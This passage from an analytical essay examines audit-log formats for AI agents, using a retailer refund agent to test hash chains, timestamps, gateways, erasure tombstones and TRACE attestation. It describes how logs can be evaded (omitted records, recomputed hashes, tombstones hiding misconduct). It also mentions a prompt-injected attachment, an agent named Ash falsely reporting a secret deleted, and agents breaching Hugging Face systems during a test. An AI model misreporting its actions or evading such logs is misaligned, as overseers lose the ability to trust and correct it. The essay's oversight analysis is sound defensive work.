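  "recording_component": "urn:gateway:retailer.example",
  "deny_reasons": ["SHOP_LIMIT_EXCEEDED"],
  "cost_estimate": {"amount": 480.00, "currency": "EUR"}
}
```

The last three fields are additions to the 12 mandatory ones. Without them, the record wouldn't show how much the agent tried to pay, because the format stores only a hash of a tool's parameters. Sharif defines `cost_estimate` as the estimated cost of an action, but his sample log uses it for the amount of a £500 payment, so the retailer can do the same.

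The record still doesn't show that the limit was €200 or that the payment service enforced it. The retailer can add both facts to `action_detail`, since software that processes the records should keep fields it doesn't recognise.

### Before or after the action

The March version didn't specify when the software had to write a record. Companies that built software from it pointed this out, and the August version added the phase field.

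Suppose the retailer's rules require a human to approve any refund above €50. The agent pays €80 without approval on Monday. On Tuesday the customer complains, and a supervisor adds an approval to the log. If the retailer writes all its records after the event, this entry looks like any other. A record written before the payment would show that someone had already approved the refund.

The phase field alone doesn't prove that the approval came before the payment, because the software that writes the record also fills in that field. The supervisor's late entry could be labelled `pre_execution` and dated Monday. The format therefore allows an outside timestamping service to sign a hash of the record with the current time. If that time is earlier than the payment service's own record of the €80, the retailer can't have invented the approval afterwards. Sharif estimates that each timestamp takes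 50 to 200 milliseconds. That delay is acceptable for a refund but slow for an agent that makes thousands of calls an hour, so the draft recommends requesting timestamps in batches. The retailer should then release a payment only after its batch has a timestamp.

Even a properly timestamped refusal shows only that the software refused the request. The agent could have reached the payment system another way, such as through an employee's login. The retailer can check by looking for the payment in the payment service's records.

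The draft requires a prior record for every `decision` that ends in refusal or escalation, and for every refused delegation. In high-risk systems, software must also write one before the agent moves money, changes data elsewhere or delegates work. A second record then gives the result. Other systems may log a refused tool call afterwards, as in the JSON example.

Counting outcomes correctly requires checking the phase of each record. In a record written before the action, `success` means the software allowed the agent to proceed. If the retailer's gateway forwards the €480 refund request and the payment service refuses it, the log will contain a `success` followed by a `denied`. A program that ignores the phase would count one successful refund and one refused refund, although no refund went out.

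### Who writes the record

Under Sharif's draft, an agent with little or no verified identity may write its own log. From level L2 upwards, the draft recommends, but does not require, logging by a separate component, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through.

An agent that controls its own log can leave things out. In case 1 of *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash reported that a secret was gone, although the email containing it was still on the provider's website. If Ash had written the only log, that log would have contained the same mistake. A gateway would have recorded the commands Ash ran, so an investigator could have seen that none of them affected the provider's copy.

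*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) makes the same point about deliberate deception. It argues that an agent's own records can help with monitoring but can't settle a dispute with an outsider. The Internet-Draft proposes that the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep separate records under a shared identifier. Each service records the request it received, not the agent's account of it.

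Sharif claims that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is too optimistic if the retailer runs the gateway, because the retailer may be liable for the agent's mistakes. A gateway protects the log from the agent but not from the agent's owner. In the implementation notes, Sharif partly addresses this by recommending two copies of the log, one for searching and one that nobody can edit. Someone other than the agent's operator would run the second copy. This could be a compliance team or an outside auditor, though the auditor would give better protection against the retailer. Someone should compare the copies every hour or every day. The retailer could still withhold a record before either copy received it.

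### What a hash chain proves

As in *The Agent Record*, each record includes a hash of the one before it:

prev_hash(*N*) = SHA-256(record *N* − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The software puts each record into a fixed layout before hashing it, so the same contents always produce the same hash. If the retailer changes `denied` to `success` in step 4, that record's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

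The retailer could hide the change by recalculating every later hash. In Sharif's benchmarks, that takes about 0.11 milliseconds per record, so a session of 20 records would take about two milliseconds. The recalculation would not hide the change if an outside party had signed the records or kept a copy of the final hash, but the draft makes signatures optional and only recommends storing that hash separately.

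Each session also starts a new hash chain. If an agent splits its work into parallel sessions, the original session's log must name the new ones, but no hash connects their logs to the original. The table shows what an auditor could detect.

| What the retailer does | Does the chain show it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits one record | Yes | – |
| Edits a record and recalculates the rest | No | Outside signatures or a stored final hash |
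| Deletes the end of a session | No, it looks like a crash | A separate copy of the log |
| Deletes an entire session | No | A separate list of sessions, or another session that names it |
| Never logs the step 9 email | No | The email provider's records |

The last row describes a limit of every hash chain, because a chain links only the records that exist. If the gateway never writes a record for step 9, the software calculates the next hash from the record for step 8, and the chain passes every check.

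To look for missing events, the auditor needs a count from someone else. If the payment service lists 1,000 refund requests for a month and the agent's log contains 990, ten are missing. The auditor should match individual requests as well as totals, because a missing record and a duplicate cancel out in the total. This works for payments and emails because another company handles them, but not when an agent only reads a file on its own machine.

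### What the format leaves out

The format has no action type for a prompt injection or an exposure of personal data. The log would record step 3 as opening an attachment, with the outcome `success`. It would also record step 9 as a `success`, because the email went out.

The retailer could put a detector's verdict in `action_detail`, but other companies wouldn't know to look for it there. The retailer could also propose a new action type, but the central registry for new types doesn't exist yet. The optional `risk_score` holds the agent's own estimate of how risky an action is, so it can't replace the detector's verdict. An agent that doesn't notice an injection will give the action a low score.

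The format handles calibration better, because a `decision` record can include the agent's confidence. This gives the 90% in step 6 a standard place, which it lacks in OpenTelemetry. An optional field for human overrides can hold both the employee's reason for paying €80 and the agent's original plan to pay €480. But the format has no obvious place to record an employee's approval of the agent's proposal, since approval isn't an override.

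**A misleading name.** Every record must include a `trust_level`, but this describes how well others have verified the agent's identity:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L0 | No cryptographic identity |
| L1 | A key that nobody else vouches for |
| L2 | An identity issued by an outside authority |
| L3 | Both parties have verified each other |
| L4 | As L3, with checks for revoked identities and continuous monitoring |

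The trust levels reflect an agent's credentials, so "identity level" would be a better name. An agent that leaks an address every day can be at L4, and a careful agent that someone runs at home may be at L0. A program that treats `trust_level` as a trust score would reward agents for having good credentials. The definitions also don't support Sharif's claim, in the section on EU law, that trust levels document how autonomously an agent operates.

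### Complete logs and privacy

Logging the text of the step 9 email would help an auditor but expose the customer's address again. Sharif's draft favours privacy by banning raw inputs and outputs from the log. A company that needs them has to keep them in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier.

A hash can't replace the text in an investigation. The auditor can use it to confirm that nobody has changed the retailer's copy of the email, but can't use it to recover the text if the retailer has deleted that copy. The same problem affects the biometric systems in Article 12, whose logs must include the input data that led to a match. A photograph can't be recovered from its hash, so those companies will need the separate store.

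Hashing also doesn't always hide the data. Although hashes generally can't be reversed, as the draft claims, someone can guess the contents and check whether the hash matches. Someone who knows the case number and format of a refund request could find the amount by trying all 100,000 possible amounts up to €1,000, which takes one second at Sharif's figure of 0.01 milliseconds per hash. The retailer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash. If it later destroys the key, nobody can guess the contents, but the hash also becomes unusable as evidence.

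EU data protection law also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as data a company must keep by law. Deleting a record would break the hash chain, so the draft replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's identifier, time and original hash but not its contents. Software that checks the chain uses the stored hash and continues to the next record.

The method has several faults:

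- **It changes the agent's history.** The draft sets the outcome of every tombstone to `success`. If the customer in the refund case asks for erasure, the refused €480 becomes a successful `lifecycle` event, and the agent's refusal rate falls.
- **It can hide misconduct.** A retailer could replace an embarrassing record with a tombstone and give data protection as the reason. The chain would pass the check.
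- **It breaks signatures.** The tombstone keeps the original signature, which no longer matches the altered record. Software that follows the draft's checking rules literally would reject it.
- **It may not erase everything.** The draft recommends keeping a hash of the full deleted content to prove that it existed. Anyone who has a copy of that content could use the hash to confirm a match.

The first fault is easy to fix by keeping the outcome and the refusal code in the tombstone. They reveal little about the customer once the amount and case number are deleted. To address the second, someone outside the retailer could approve each deletion and sign the tombstone.

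The retailer should also plan for erasure when it designs the log. If it keeps customers' details in a separate store and uses random case numbers in the log, it can usually delete the details and leave the log unchanged. It must then keep customers' names out of free-text fields, such as the employee's reason for an override.

### Hardware attestation: TRACE

Sharif's format records the agent's version only as text, so the retailer can write "2.1.0" while running something else, and neither a signature nor a hash chain will reveal the mismatch. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to solve this with hardware. The security company OPAQUE developed the specification with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August, the Linux Foundation announced that it would govern the specification (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

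In attestation, the processor generally hashes the software as it loads, then signs the hash with a key built into the chip. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. If the retailer has changed the software, the hashes differ. TRACE also uses an AMD technology that encrypts the program's memory so that the cloud company's administrators can't read it.

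A TRACE record links the environment and the software to the policies in force, the classes of data involved and the tools the agent used. For the refund agent, the record could show the payment service that the approved version was running with a €200 limit. This would help with the problem Hu and colleagues raised, that a key stays the same when someone replaces the software behind it. But if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, the retailer's hardware can't attest to the model, so the model provider would have to supply its own attestation.

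Kuehlewind and Birkholz distinguish attestation from transparency logs, in which an outside service registers each record and issues a receipt. Attestation helps show that a record is authentic, and a receipt shows that it existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since. TRACE combines the two. A retailer that had registered step 4 could no longer delete the record unnoticed, though it could still fail to register the step at all.

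Attestation shows which software was running, but that software may have faults. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, therefore goes too far when he claims that TRACE can prove what AI agents "actually did". In step 9, the approved agent, with the approved policy and the approved email tool, sent another customer's address. A TRACE record of that step would still be valid. TRACE also wouldn't show whether the employee in step 7 looked at the photos before approving €80.

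OPAQUE argues for TRACE by citing the attack in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The company points out that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls were in force. An attested record could have proved that afterwards, but it wouldn't have shown whether the controls were strong enough. It might also have contained nothing about what the agents did once outside the attested environment.

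There is little evidence yet of how TRACE performs in practice. Its software library had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so the count is a poor measure of how many companies use it.

Attestation could be most useful for the recorder. Suppose the retailer runs its gateway in attested hardware and keeps the only payment credential inside it. The agent then can't pay anyone without going through the gateway, and the payment service can verify that the gateway's software logs every request before forwarding it. A hash chain alone can't reveal payments that were never logged. Attestation would largely close that gap as long as nobody has a second credential, which the payment service can check because it issues the credentials.
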